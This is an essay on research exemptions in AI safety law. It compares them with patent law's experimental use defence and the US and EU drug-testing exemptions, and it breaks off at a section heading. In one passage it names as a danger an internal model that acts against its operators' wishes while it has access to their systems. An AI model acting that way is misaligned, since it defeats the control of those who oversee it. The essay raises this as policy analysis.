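# Research exemptions in AI safety rules and whether they let risky development escape scrutiny

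## What a research exemption is and when it becomes a loophole

A research exemption frees an activity from a legal duty or liability because the activity is research, testing or development. Patent and copyright law have long had such exemptions. Newer AI safety laws often contain them too, or get much the same result by starting most duties only when a developer releases a model. Lawmakers usually exempt research because they do not want to require paperwork for experiments that may never affect anyone outside the laboratory. The worry about AI is that some work inside the laboratory could itself be dangerous, and an exemption would then remove the outside scrutiny it needs.

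Suppose a company trains a powerful model, never sells it, and uses it every day to build the next one. This could count as research, because nobody outside the company has used the model and the system it helps to build is still an experiment, but the company also depends on the model as a working tool. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe such a system as "R&D" by the organisation's own label and "operational" by function. They have real practice in mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that its model Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Anthropic does sell Claude, so the example is only a loose match, but a company could do the same work with a model that it keeps to itself.

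### How an exemption switches off a duty

A legal duty specifies who it covers, what triggers it, and what those people must then do. Suppose a town requires anyone who runs a kitchen to pass a hygiene inspection before serving food to the public. Serving the public triggers the duty, so a cook who never does so doesn't need an inspection. An exemption removes a duty that would otherwise apply. For example, the town might let cooks offer the public free tastings of new recipes without an inspection.

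Whether a limit is part of a rule or a separate exemption can affect who has to prove what. In criminal law, the prosecution has to prove every element of an offence, but a legislature can sometimes require the accused to prove a defence. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer held, roughly, that the choice is only a matter of drafting, because adding an exception to a rule just changes the rule. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, disagrees. On a sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel", the limit about personnel is part of the rule. A doctor who runs in to treat a heart attack relies on something outside the rule, which stays as it was.

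A lawmaker can spare AI research from a rule in two ways. If the rule applies only once a system is released, a developer that has released nothing does not need an exemption or have to notify anyone. If the rule covers all development but exempts research, the lawmaker can require developers to come forward and show that they qualify. Both versions may spare the same work, but the regulator knows far more under the second.

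Exemptions also differ in what they depend on. A purpose test is based on why someone does the work, so the town exempts a cook who is trying out recipes. A beneficiary test is based on who does the work, so the town might exempt a cookery school whatever it cooks. Under a stage test, the exemption lasts until a set point, such as the first paid meal. A conditional exemption holds only while the cook follows stated safeguards, such as telling the inspector that the test kitchen exists and storing raw meat in a separate fridge. Lawmakers often combine these.

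Suppose a kitchen is closed to the public but feeds its own fifty staff every day, and its owner describes each lunch as a recipe trial. The town has extended its inspection duty to every kitchen, with exemptions. Under a purpose test, the exemption depends on whether the inspector believes the owner. Under a beneficiary test, the kitchen is not exempt, because the owner does not run a school. A stage test that ends at the first paid meal exempts this kitchen indefinitely, while one that ends at the first meal served to anyone, including staff, exempts it only until the first day's lunch. Under a conditional exemption, the inspector at least knows where the kitchen is.

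### Three things people call a loophole

A loophole is a gap through which activity escapes a rule that lawmakers meant to cover it. The legal reference entry *Loophole* similarly defines it as an omission or ambiguity in a document through which someone can evade the document's intent. Both definitions depend on intent, so an exemption is not a loophole merely because it leaves a risky activity unregulated. In debate, though, people use the word for at least three situations, each of which requires different evidence.

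Lawmakers sometimes exempt an activity deliberately, and the evidence is usually public. The law may address the activity directly, an official statement may give the reasons, or someone may have raised the problem in debate and lost. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer, excludes systems made and supplied solely for scientific research but keeps other AI systems under the Act even when researchers use them. A laboratory that relies on the exclusion for a system of the first kind is using it as legislators intended. Anyone who objects to that use is disagreeing with the policy rather than identifying a loophole.

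In other cases the boundary is unclear because lawmakers left a word undefined or did not foresee a case, and careful readers disagree about the answer. One example is internal deployment, which means making a model available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this. Kwon and Casper lean towards coverage in most cases, but grant that key boundaries remain untested. While the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholar Liane Colonna argued that modern research mixes public and private bodies, and that a law which ignores this invites regulatory arbitrage, meaning arranging one's affairs to fall under the lighter rule. The notice for Colonna's talk, Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), describes a fear that actors will use the exemption "as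 a shield". An unclear boundary makes that possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it.

People who call a research exemption a loophole usually mean that developers deliberately relabel other work as research. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) borrow the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To qualify, the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense. Presenting market-oriented work as R&D would meet all three requirements. They concede that little avoision has been documented under the AI Act so far, because the law is new and firms are still working out their response, so much of their case rests on precedents from other fields.

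Tax law offers a precedent in which the relabelling of other spending as research has been estimated. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that cut a firm's income tax rate to 15 per cent if, among other requirements, its R&D spending passed a set share of revenue. The ordinary rate was 33 per cent before 2008 and 25 per cent after. Firms bunched just above the threshold, which on its own could simply mean that the tax cut led them to do more research. But their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point, and since Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, a firm could easily move a cost from one line to the other. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was relabelled. The rest was real, so the programme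 still produced much of the research the government wanted, even though firms were gaming the rule.

This is close to the best evidence of relabelling one could expect, and it would be hard to reproduce for advanced AI. The method requires many firms, a numerical threshold and itemised returns. Few companies build frontier models (general-purpose models near the limit of current capability), and no regulator has comparable records of what those companies do with the models in-house.

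It is more practical to judge a single programme, as the International Court of Justice did in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The international whaling convention exempts the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan had issued permits under that exemption for a programme called JARPA II. The Court examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, holding that Japan's own view of the purpose could not alone settle the question. Japan had set a target of about 850 minke whales a year with no end date, and the Court found no evidence that it had studied whether non-lethal methods would be enough. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives. The judges found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits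 fell outside the exemption.

The Court accepted that the programme could broadly count as scientific research but ruled against it, because an activity can include research that does not explain its scale. It also declined to base its decision on the motives of individual officials, and held that selling the whale meat was not enough by itself to disqualify the programme. A tribunal can therefore reject a research label without finding that anyone lied. For an AI model, the matching evidence might be how many staff use it and for what, whether anyone wrote down a research question, and whether the use has a planned end.

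*A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with a mismatch between a law's text and its purpose. It compares legal rules to voting rules, which a clever chair can always manipulate through the agenda, and argues that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more blame than the chair. If this is right, better drafting will never remove every loophole. Lawmakers could still compare two drafts by how much dangerous work each lets escape scrutiny, which is the comparison that matters for AI safety.

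### The stages of AI development and the usual duties

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In training, they run very large amounts of data through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also attributes a growing share of recent progress to further training after the initial run and to extra computation when the model is used, so a model's abilities can keep changing long after the most expensive step.

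Evaluation means testing what the model can do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether it can do seriously harmful things, often with its safeguards reduced. In internal deployment, staff use the model for their own work. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development because the model is already performing tasks and generating value. They add that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal model can have permissions no customer's model would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service the developer controls or through published weights, which nobody can recall.

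Training, testing and daily use overlap in practice. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that Anthropic gave staff successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, for provisional use and evaluation. This overlap makes a stage test hard to apply, because the test needs an identifiable moment when the exemption ends.

Four safety duties come up again and again in proposals and statutes:

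- Risk assessment, in which the developer works out how a model could cause serious harm and what would prevent it.
- Security, above all the protection of the weights against theft.
- Incident reporting, so that an authority hears about serious failures.
- Outside testing by people whom the developer does not control.

Much of this was still voluntary in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few legal regimes were beginning to require such practices.

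The duties in AI safety rules may need to start at different times. A duty to secure a model's weights starts late if it starts at release, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Incident reporting makes little sense before anyone uses the model, but use by the developer's own staff can be enough to cause an incident. A duty to tell customers about a model's limits can wait until there are customers.

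### The loophole argument in four premises

The case against research exemptions in AI safety law comes down to this:

1. Serious danger can arise before a developer releases a model.
2. Safety duties begin at release, or they exempt research.
3. Developers control the label, because they decide what to call research and how much of it outsiders see.
4. Developers have reason to use the label.

Some dangerous capability research, meaning work on making models able to do more rather than on making them safe, will escape the scrutiny lawmakers intended for it.

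The danger might be theft of the weights, misuse by an insider, or a model that acts against its operators' wishes while it has access to their systems. The claim about when duties begin is more true of some statutes than others. California's and New York's, for instance, include some duties about internal use.

The argument about control of the label depends on what regulators can find out for themselves. Users, journalists, competitors and independent researchers all examine a released model, but the company is nearly the only source of information about an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe how this can create a circular problem. A regulator needs facts such as a model's capabilities and training computation to show that the law applies, but it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

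Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. That would matter a great deal to a start-up, but it is well under one per cent of what a leading model costs to develop. Frontier developers' motive for using a research exemption must therefore have more to do with time and secrecy than with fees. Kwon and Casper argue that the advantage from automating scarce expertise is too valuable for companies to give up, and that disclosure puts trade secrets at risk. A company can also keep a model in-house because it doubts that the model is safe enough to sell, and it is hard for outsiders to tell this motive from the commercial one.

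If a model can be dangerous before release and the developer's duties start late, there is a gap even when every developer is honest, and lawmakers may have left it on purpose. The accusation of relabelling also depends on the claims about control and motive. Relabelling needs a different remedy too. Starting the duties at an earlier stage would close the gap for honest developers, but if developers are going to relabel their work, someone outside the company also has to be able to check what the model is doing.

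## Patent law's experimental use defence and the test of purpose

For two centuries, American patent courts have had to decide when to believe defendants who say they were only experimenting. A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after filing. In exchange, the inventor publishes a description of how it works. Infringement does not require a sale, so a scientist who builds a patented machine just to check the description could be liable for making it. But the description is meant to help others learn from the invention and improve on it, which is hard to do without trying it out. American judges therefore created the experimental use defence, a test based on the defendant's purpose, with no wording in the patent statute to guide them.

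### Two versions of the rule in 1813

The defence began with Whittemore v. Cutter, a dispute over a machine for making the cards used to comb cotton and wool. Justice Joseph Story approved an instruction that the jury should find infringement only if the defendant had meant to profit from making or using the machine. According to *Are Statutory Changes Coming to the Common Law Experimental Use Exception*, by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, Story reasoned that the legislature could never have intended to punish someone who built a machine "merely for philosophical experiments", or to find out whether it worked as described. Natural science was then called "natural philosophy", and FindLaw's *The Looming Crisis Over the Research Use Exception To Patent Infringement* argues that Story meant "scientific". Later in the case, in *Whittemore et al. v. Cutter* (1813), the Circuit Court for Massachusetts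 allowed only nominal damages where the patent owner could prove no more than that the defendant had made the machine.

Story restated the rule that autumn in a case that had nothing to do with research. In *Sawin et al. v. Guild* (1813), before the same Circuit Court, the owners of a patented machine for cutting nails had failed to pay a debt, and a deputy sheriff seized and sold the materials of three of their machines. They sued him for infringement, because the statute forbade anyone to sell the invention without their written consent. Story rejected the claim, since it would have let debtors shield their wealth from creditors by investing it in patented machines. In reaching that result, he described Whittemore as holding that making a machine is an offence only "with an intent to use for profit", and then added a second version, that the maker must intend to "deprive the owner of the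 lawful rewards of his discovery".

The two versions can lead to different results. Suppose a company builds a rival's patented machine to study it and design something better. The company hopes to profit, but while it is only studying the machine it takes no customers from the owner. It probably infringes under the first version but probably not under the second. The sheriff's case didn't require Story to choose between them. Later American courts built on the version about profit, which looks at the defendant's motive, and gave little weight to the one about harm to the owner.

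### How a university's research became its business

John Madey was a physicist at Stanford who owned two patents on equipment for free electron lasers, which produce light from a beam of fast-moving electrons. Duke University recruited him in 1988, and he moved his laboratory there a year later and ran it for almost a decade. Duke removed him as director in 1997. Duke said he had managed the laboratory badly, while Madey said Duke wanted to use the equipment for research outside the scope of its government funding and resented his objections. He resigned in 1998, and when Duke continued to operate some of the equipment, he sued it for infringing his patents.

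The trial court accepted Duke's defence. It interpreted experimental use as covering work done solely for research, academic or experimental purposes, and it relied on Duke's patent policy, which described the university as dedicated to teaching and research and not working principally to develop patents or commercial applications. Madey pointed out that Duke had set an hourly fee for industrial users of the laboratory, though it had not yet charged it, and that the laboratory's website expressed interest in corporate partnerships. The court still held that Madey had failed to show a commercial purpose.

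In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases from across the United States, reversed that ruling. It first addressed the burden of proof. The trial court had made Madey prove that Duke's use was not experimental, as if that were part of proving infringement. The Federal Circuit treated experimental use as a defence, so Duke had to establish it.

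The judges then considered the scope of the defence, which they had confined in earlier cases to acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". One of those cases, Roche v. Bolar (1984), concerned a company testing a generic drug, and Congress later passed a separate exemption for such tests. In another precedent, Pitcairn v. United States (1976), the government had used helicopters with patented rotors to test lifting ability and other features. The court refused the defence because the helicopters also served the government's "legitimate business".

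The Federal Circuit applied the same idea to a university. The judges accepted that Duke might run projects with no commercial application, but held that these still furthered its legitimate business, which included educating students and faculty. The projects also helped to "increase the status of the institution and lure lucrative research grants". An act that furthered the institution's business therefore could not qualify for the defence, whether or not anyone hoped to make money from it, and non-profit status did not settle the matter. The court added in a footnote that Duke was "not shy" about licensing its own patents, which earned it substantial revenue. The court did not find Duke liable. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply the narrower test, and left Duke free to argue that the government had a licence covering the work. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case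 in 2003.

Most academic lawyers were appalled. Cai, in *Madey v. Duke University*, concluded that such a broad notion of legitimate business practically eliminated the defence for academic research. Saunders (2003) argued that the Federal Circuit was wrong to treat university research as driven by competition for prestige, students and grants. The court had a point about Duke, which did compete for all three, but the same reasoning works against any organisation. A laboratory that spends money on an experiment normally does so because the experiment serves its aims, so hobbyists are about the only people who can still use the defence.

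### Academics mostly ignored the ruling

Weschler (2004) reported that critics expected research to move overseas, to countries with less strict patent laws. American universities were then spending more than $30 billion a year on research and development.

Two years after the ruling, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005), in *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research*, tested whether anything like this had happened in a heavily patented field. They mailed a questionnaire to 1,125 biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories. They received 414 replies, a response rate of 40 per cent after excluding people who had retired, died or could not be reached. Because that rate is modest, they also compared a sample of respondents with non-respondents and found that the two groups had similar numbers of patents and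 publications.

Only 5 per cent of the academics regularly checked for patents on what they used in their research. Eight, or about 2 per cent, had begun checking since Madey. Universities had responded somewhat more. Their notices telling researchers to respect patents had reached 22 per cent of respondents, compared with 15 per cent who recalled one from five years earlier. But the notices made little difference, since 5.9 per cent of recipients checked for patents and 4.5 per cent of the others did.

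Of the 381 academics who answered the question, 32 believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Twenty-four asked the owner for permission. Five went ahead without asking, though Walsh and colleagues suspected the true number was higher. Four had to change their approach and five had to wait more than a month, but nobody abandoned a project and almost none paid a fee.

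So academics continued their research without starting to comply. Most didn't know which patents they might be infringing. A survey could miss projects that patents had discouraged from the outset, so Walsh and colleagues also asked about the last major project each person had considered and dropped. Lack of funding was an important reason for 62 per cent, and patents on things the project needed were an important reason for 3 per cent. Drug researchers and industry scientists reported more trouble than the rest, and industry scientists were also more likely to check for patents.

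A later study, *Where excludability matters* (Walsh, Cohen and Cho, 2007), drew on responses from 507 academics and again found that patents hardly affected access to knowledge. But in a separate survey of American scientists, which Eisenberg (2008) reviews in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, a quarter of academics and 40 per cent of industry respondents reported difficulty obtaining protected technology. Companies sometimes ignored patents too. *Effects of research tool patents on biotechnology innovation in a developing country*, a survey of South Korean firms, quotes an earlier finding by Walsh and colleagues that a third of their industrial respondents had occasionally used patented research tools without a licence.

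Eisenberg's explanation is that a patent owner has to find the infringer and then decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. An academic who isn't selling anything is hard to detect, and a lawsuit would recover little money. German researchers in one interview study described infringement "behind locked laboratory doors". Scientists who want physical materials such as cell lines, however, have to ask whoever holds them. In the 2005 survey, 19 per cent of academics had failed to get the last material they requested, and for 8 per cent of requests, negotiations over terms stopped the research for more than a month.

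If a legislature narrowed the research exemption in an AI safety law until almost nothing qualified, developers might still carry on as before if nobody outside could see what they were doing. Requiring developers to come forward before they start would shift the burden onto them, much as scientists have to request a cell line before they can use it. The AI requirement would be easier to evade, though, because a company that has trained its own model can use it without telling anyone. Missed violations would also be more serious than in patent law, where owners who tolerated academic infringement were mostly giving up small sums of their own money. A regulator who misses a dangerous AI experiment leaves other people exposed to the risk.

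### Experimenting on an invention and experimenting with it

Reformers have tried to move American law away from a test of motive. A 1990 House bill, which did not pass, would have exempted research on patented inventions generally, with a narrower exemption for inventions whose main purpose was research. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office invited comments on the defence, and Fish & Richardson's *Should the Experimental Use Exception Be Broadened?* compared different countries' rules to help people respond. The defence was still narrow in 2025, when IPWatchdog's *Navigating the Narrow Confines of the Common Law Experimental Use Exemption* reviewed it.

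Much of the debate comes back to the distinction between experimenting on an invention and experimenting with it, which the patent lawyers' association LAIPLA (2016) credits to the law professor Janice Mueller. Someone who takes apart a patented microscope to see how it works, or to improve it, is experimenting on the invention, while someone who looks at a cell through the microscope is experimenting with it, and is using it just as a paying customer would. On this view, the law should permit the first kind of experiment and require a licence for the second. The distinction fits the second of Story's two versions, because a scientist who uses the microscope for its ordinary purpose without paying deprives its owner of a sale.

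European statutes draw a similar line. Section 60(5)(b) of the UK Patents Act 1977 exempts acts done "for experimental purposes relating to the subject-matter of the invention", and Article 27(b) of the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, which covers many EU countries, uses almost the same words. The UK Act also has a separate exemption for private, non-commercial acts. Because Parliament put the non-commercial condition only in that exemption, a company can rely on the experimental one even if it hopes to make money. Belgium goes further and exempts scientific work done on or with a patented invention.

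The English Court of Appeal still limited the defence in Monsanto v. Stauffer (1985), a case about field trials of a weedkiller. It held that a trial could count as an experiment if it was run to test a hypothesis or discover something unknown, but not if it was run to show a customer or regulator that a product works.

German courts have been more generous to companies. In Klinische Versuche I ("clinical trials"), decided in 1995, the Federal Court of Justice allowed trials of a patented protein, interferon gamma, against diseases for which doctors did not yet use it. The trials qualified because they sought new knowledge about the protein itself, and the company's commercial aims did not disqualify them. In Klinische Versuche II (1997), which concerned the blood-cell hormone erythropoietin, the court extended the exemption to trials that gathered data for regulatory approval. It said the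 exemption would not cover tests unrelated to the technical content of the patent, tests on a larger scale than the experiment justified, or tests meant to disrupt the owner's sales. As with the International Court of Justice's approach to Japan's whaling, a judge can apply the limit on scale without deciding what anyone secretly wanted.

Madey might have had a similar outcome in Europe, but it would have depended on what each experiment studied, not on Duke's wish for grants and prestige. The exemption would probably have protected research on the lasers themselves. In most countries, though, Duke would have needed a licence to use them to study other materials, which is what most laboratories want a laser for.

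### A company laboratory that does basic science

Almost every research institution has mixed purposes, so a court applying a purpose test has to decide how far ahead to look. The Federal Circuit considered what the research ultimately did for Duke, which left almost nobody with a defence. The German court asked only what the experiment was meant to find out, so it accepted research by companies that had a product in mind. A position between the two that still depends on motive seems unlikely to be stable. Wording such as "sole purpose", which the EU AI Act uses in one of its exemptions, makes the choice more important, because a court can nearly always find a second purpose.

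Suppose an AI company runs a laboratory that studies why neural networks learn some tasks suddenly and others gradually. Its staff publish everything and build no products. The laboratory would still fail the American test, because its work attracts recruits and may help the company train its next model. It might fail even if it threw the results away. IPWatchdog describes a business called SRC that made 10,000 mailing forms to test them and the machine that produced them. According to SRC's technical director, it sold none of the early forms and threw them away after evaluating them. The court still found a commercial purpose in keeping with SRC's legitimate business. An AI law with the same test would apply its full duties to the laboratory's smallest experiments, and to a university group doing identical work.

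Under the German approach, the laboratory qualifies for the exemption because its experiments are about the networks themselves. So does a team trying to make its company's strongest model better at breaking into computer systems, because it is also experimenting on the model. A company that uses an unreleased model every day to write the code for its successor does not qualify, since it is working "with" the model as an ordinary tool rather than experimenting "on" it. However, the exemption would cover training a far more capable model to see what it can do, even though the danger may come from that experiment. Patent law can freely permit the study of a patented microscope because this does not harm the patent owner, but studying a dangerous model can be risky in itself. A safety law that borrowed the European wording would therefore also need some measure of how much harm the experiment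 could do.

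## Patent law's exemption for drug approval testing and how far it has stretched

American judges have kept the experimental use defence very narrow. In 1984 Congress created a separate exemption for drug companies that use a patented invention to gather information for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. The courts have mostly widened this exemption since.

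### A generic maker's head start

Roche held the patent on flurazepam, the active ingredient in its sleeping pill Dalmane, until 17 January 1984. Bolar, a generic drug maker, planned to start selling a copy as soon as possible after that date. FDA approval could take more than two years, so in mid-1983 Bolar bought five kilograms of the ingredient from a foreign manufacturer and prepared to test its own capsules. Roche sued, and the trial court sided with Bolar because the use was small and experimental.

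In *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co* (1984), the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling. It reasoned that Bolar wanted the test data "solely for business reasons" and that the tests were "no trifle" in their economic effect, however little of the drug they used. Bolar also argued on policy grounds that if competitors could not begin testing until a patent expired, the owner would keep the market to itself for two years longer than patent law allowed. The judges said this was a matter for Congress, which already had bills on the subject. The drug industry's trade association saw no need for change and, in a brief reported by the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, accused Bolar of taking a "compulsory license without compensation".

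Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act within five months. The approval process had delayed both a company's sales at the start of a drug patent and its rivals' sales after the patent expired. A patent then lasted seventeen years, so a company that needed eight years to get a patented drug approved had nine left in which to sell it. But if a rival had to wait for the patent to expire and then spend two years on tests and approval, the company had eleven years without competition. The Act let owners extend some patents by up to five years to make up for the first delay, and in exchange its research exemption let rivals do their testing before the patent expired. Courts have relied on this bargain when deciding how far the exemption reaches.

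### Two phrases that pull against each other

The exemption, section 271(e)(1) of the US patent statute, lets a company work with someone else's patented invention "solely for uses reasonably related to" producing information and submitting it under a federal drug law. The word "solely" suggests a strict limit, but "reasonably related" seems to loosen it.

The Federal Circuit reads "solely" to mean that every use must have a reasonable connection to information for the FDA, whatever the company's motives. A company can therefore keep the exemption when it runs a trial that the FDA will want to see and also hopes that the participating doctors will become customers. The exemption differs in this respect from the defence that Duke University lost in Madey, where the court treated any connection with the institution's business as enough to defeat it. Here a company can be openly commercial,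 as long as a court can see how the work might produce information for the regulator.

### From generic drugs to devices and early research

The first big extension was to medical devices. Medtronic was testing an implantable defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm, and the owner of two patents sued. The exemption mentions only laws that regulate "drugs", but the main federal statute on drugs also regulates devices. In *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Medtronic, Inc.* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled six to two for Medtronic. It called the wording "not plainly comprehensible on anyone's view" and found no clear answer in the legislative history either, so it relied on the structure of the 1984 Act. The Act let owners of device patents apply for the extra years, and if the exemption left devices out, those owners would get that benefit without giving anything up.

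Merck v. Integra moved the exemption's boundary to a much earlier stage of research. Scientists at the Scripps Research Institute, paid by the German company Merck KGaA, were testing peptides (short chains of amino acids) that might stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. Integra owned patents on related peptides and won a $15 million jury verdict. Unlike Bolar, Merck was looking for a new drug rather than copying an old one, and most of the candidates would never reach the FDA. The Federal Circuit refused the exemption. The law review article *Integra v. Merck* quotes the court's holding that extending the exemption to the development of new drugs would "ignore its language and context".

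The US Supreme Court (2005) unanimously disagreed. It held that the exemption covers laboratory work before human trials, at least when there is a reasonable basis to believe that the compound could be the subject of an FDA submission and that the experiments will produce the kinds of information such a submission needs. Work on drug candidates that fail can therefore qualify, since nobody knows in advance which ones will fail. But the exemption does not cover basic research on a compound if the scientist has no particular drug in mind and no reasonable belief that the compound will have the effect a drug would need. This protects a company developing a product more than a scientist who is merely curious, which is the reverse of what Justice Story had in mind in 1813.

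The Supreme Court left open whether the exemption covers research tools, meaning patented inventions that scientists use to study something else. The Federal Circuit took up part of that question in Proveris v. Innovasystems (2008). Innovasystems sold an instrument that measured the spray from inhalers and nasal pumps, and its customers used the measurements in their FDA applications. The court refused the exemption because the instrument itself did not need FDA approval. Its maker had therefore never faced the delay that Congress wanted to remove, and the patent on it could not have been extended either. Medical devices had come under the exemption in 1990 as part of a bargain that paired it with patent extensions, and the instrument fell outside that bargain.

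The same problem arose again when REGENXBIO sued Sarepta for using patented cells to make a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Sarepta argued that its work was preparation for the FDA. A Delaware court rejected this argument, according to Life Sciences IP Review's *Hatch-Waxman can't offer 'safe harbour' defence in gene therapy case* (2022). In February 2026 the Federal Circuit revived the lawsuit, but it ruled only on whether the cells could be patented and left the exemption unchanged, according to Dinsmore's *Federal Circuit Clarifies §101 Eligibility for Recombinant Cells in Regenxbio V. Sarepta*.

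### Testing that continues after approval

Drug makers keep testing a product for as long as they sell it. If all of that testing qualified, a company could rely on the exemption for the product's entire commercial life. For about four years, the Federal Circuit gave conflicting signals about whether companies could do this.

Classen v. Biogen (2011) concerned patents on choosing vaccination schedules by comparing how often chronic immune disorders followed each one. The defendants had taken part in studies of vaccines already on the market. The court held that the exemption does not cover information that a company routinely reports to the FDA long after approval. In Momenta v. Amphastar (2012), it appeared to say the opposite. Amphastar sold a generic blood thinner and allegedly used Momenta's patented method to check each batch before sale. The FDA required the checks, but Amphastar only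 had to keep the records for possible inspection, not send in the results. The court counted keeping the records as a "submission" and threw out an order that had stopped the sales.

The Momenta majority said the cases differed because the FDA required Amphastar's tests but had not required the vaccine studies. The make-up of the panels probably mattered too. Judge Moore dissented in Classen and wrote the opinion in Momenta, while Chief Judge Rader was in the majority in Classen and dissented in Momenta. In 2015 the Federal Circuit reversed its position in the Momenta dispute, holding that routine quality checks during commercial production fall outside the exemption. Tests after approval can still qualify if they produce non-routine information for the FDA, such as data for a new use of the drug.

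Amgen v. Hospira (2019) shows how a court can apply the exemption when a company builds up stock while testing a product. Hospira was developing a copy of Amgen's version of erythropoietin, the hormone at issue in the second German clinical trials case. Before the patent expired, Hospira made 21 batches and claimed the exemption for all of them. The trial judge told the jury to consider each batch separately, and that an additional commercial purpose would not disqualify a batch made for uses reasonably related to FDA approval. The jury still found that only seven batches qualified, after hearing evidence that Hospira had planned to sell some of the others. It awarded Amgen $70 million, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict.

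Of these cases, Hospira's comes closest to relabelling. The jury could accept the testing and reject the stockpile without deciding whether the whole programme was genuine research, because each drug batch is a separate object with its own production records. A company's use of an AI model would be harder to divide, since the same copy can run an experiment and write commercial code on the same day.

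### Two heart valves in a bag

In September 2019, Meril, an Indian company that already sold an artificial heart valve in Europe, began preparing an application to the FDA. That month an employee carried two sample valves to a medical conference in San Francisco. Neither side disputed that the samples stayed in the bag, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Applies Safe Harbor to Imported Medical Device Samples* (2024). Edwards Lifesciences, a competitor, sued Meril for importing them.

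In Edwards v. Meril (2024), the Federal Circuit ruled 2–1 for Meril. Meril needed doctors to run its American trials and could recruit them at the conference, so the majority found that bringing the valves there was reasonably related to a future submission. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a digest of patent rulings, summarises the holding as applying regardless of why Meril imported the samples. Judge Lourie, dissenting, accepted that the court's precedents supported Meril but thought they were wrong because they gave the word "solely" no effect, and he asked the full court to reconsider them. The full court declined in August 2024, according to *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Scope of Safe Harbor Defense to Patent Infringement* by Fenwick, the firm that represented Meril.

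Lourie's reading of "solely" is more convincing. The majority treats the statute as if it covered "any use reasonably related to" an FDA submission, which makes "solely" unnecessary, or necessary only to exclude cases like Hospira's extra batches. But it is hard to see what Edwards lost when two valves sat in a bag, and a stricter test would have made courts search for hidden motives again, as they had done with Duke.

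The exemption also limits what a court can order after a company has lost a patent case. Avadel's sleep drug Lumryz infringed a patent owned by Jazz Pharmaceuticals, and a trial judge barred Avadel from starting new clinical trials of it. Crouch (2025), in *Clinical Trials Get a Legal Shield*, explains that the Federal Circuit lifted the ban in May 2025 because the statute protects such trials even when the drug already on sale infringes. The judge had also forbidden open-label extensions, in which patients keep taking the drug after a trial ends and everyone knows what they are taking. The Federal Circuit lifted that ban too, but because the judge had skipped the usual test for granting an injunction, according to IP Update's *Hatch-Waxman or Not, Clinical Trials Aren't Subject to Injunction*. It is still undecided whether the exemption covers such extensions, which can look a lot like ordinary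 treatment.

### Europe widens its version by legislation

Since 2004, the European Union has had a "Bolar exemption" from patent infringement, named after a drug company that lost a US patent case over such testing. It covers the "necessary studies and trials" for approving generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), along with "the consequential practical requirements". Countries have applied it differently. Heuking's *Bolar Revisited* (2026) notes that Germany protects trials meant for regulators outside the EU, while France does not. Courts in Germany and Poland also disagreed about whether the exemption covered a supplier that sold a patented ingredient to a company that needed it for tests.

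A large reform of EU medicines law extends the exemption well beyond testing. Crowell & Moring's *The New EU Pharma Package* (2026) analyses the compromise text of March 2026, which HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026) expected legislators to adopt unchanged. Under Article 85 of that text, a generic maker can apply for a price, seek reimbursement from health services and bid for public contracts while the patent is still in force. Suppliers get the same protection. The activities must serve only the permitted purposes, and the company cannot sell the drug or offer it for sale until the patent expires. Lawyers expect disputes about when a bid counts as an offer for sale.

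The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. Governments have to write it into national law in the meantime, so companies still depend on the old exemption. The generic maker Zentiva has already tried to rely on the new exemption. It told the Court of Appeal of the Unified Patent Court that its application for a price in Portugal should not count against it, because the coming law would permit such applications. The court answered that draft legislation had no bearing on the case.

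The European Community once challenged Canada's version of this exemption before the World Trade Organization, as a critic recalls in Wolters Kluwer's *The proposed broader "Bolar" Exception*. In 2000, a panel let Canada keep its exemption for testing but rejected a separate rule that let generic makers stockpile drugs during a patent's last six months. The American jury drew roughly the same distinction between Hospira's batches.

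### Did companies exploit the exemption or did courts apply it?

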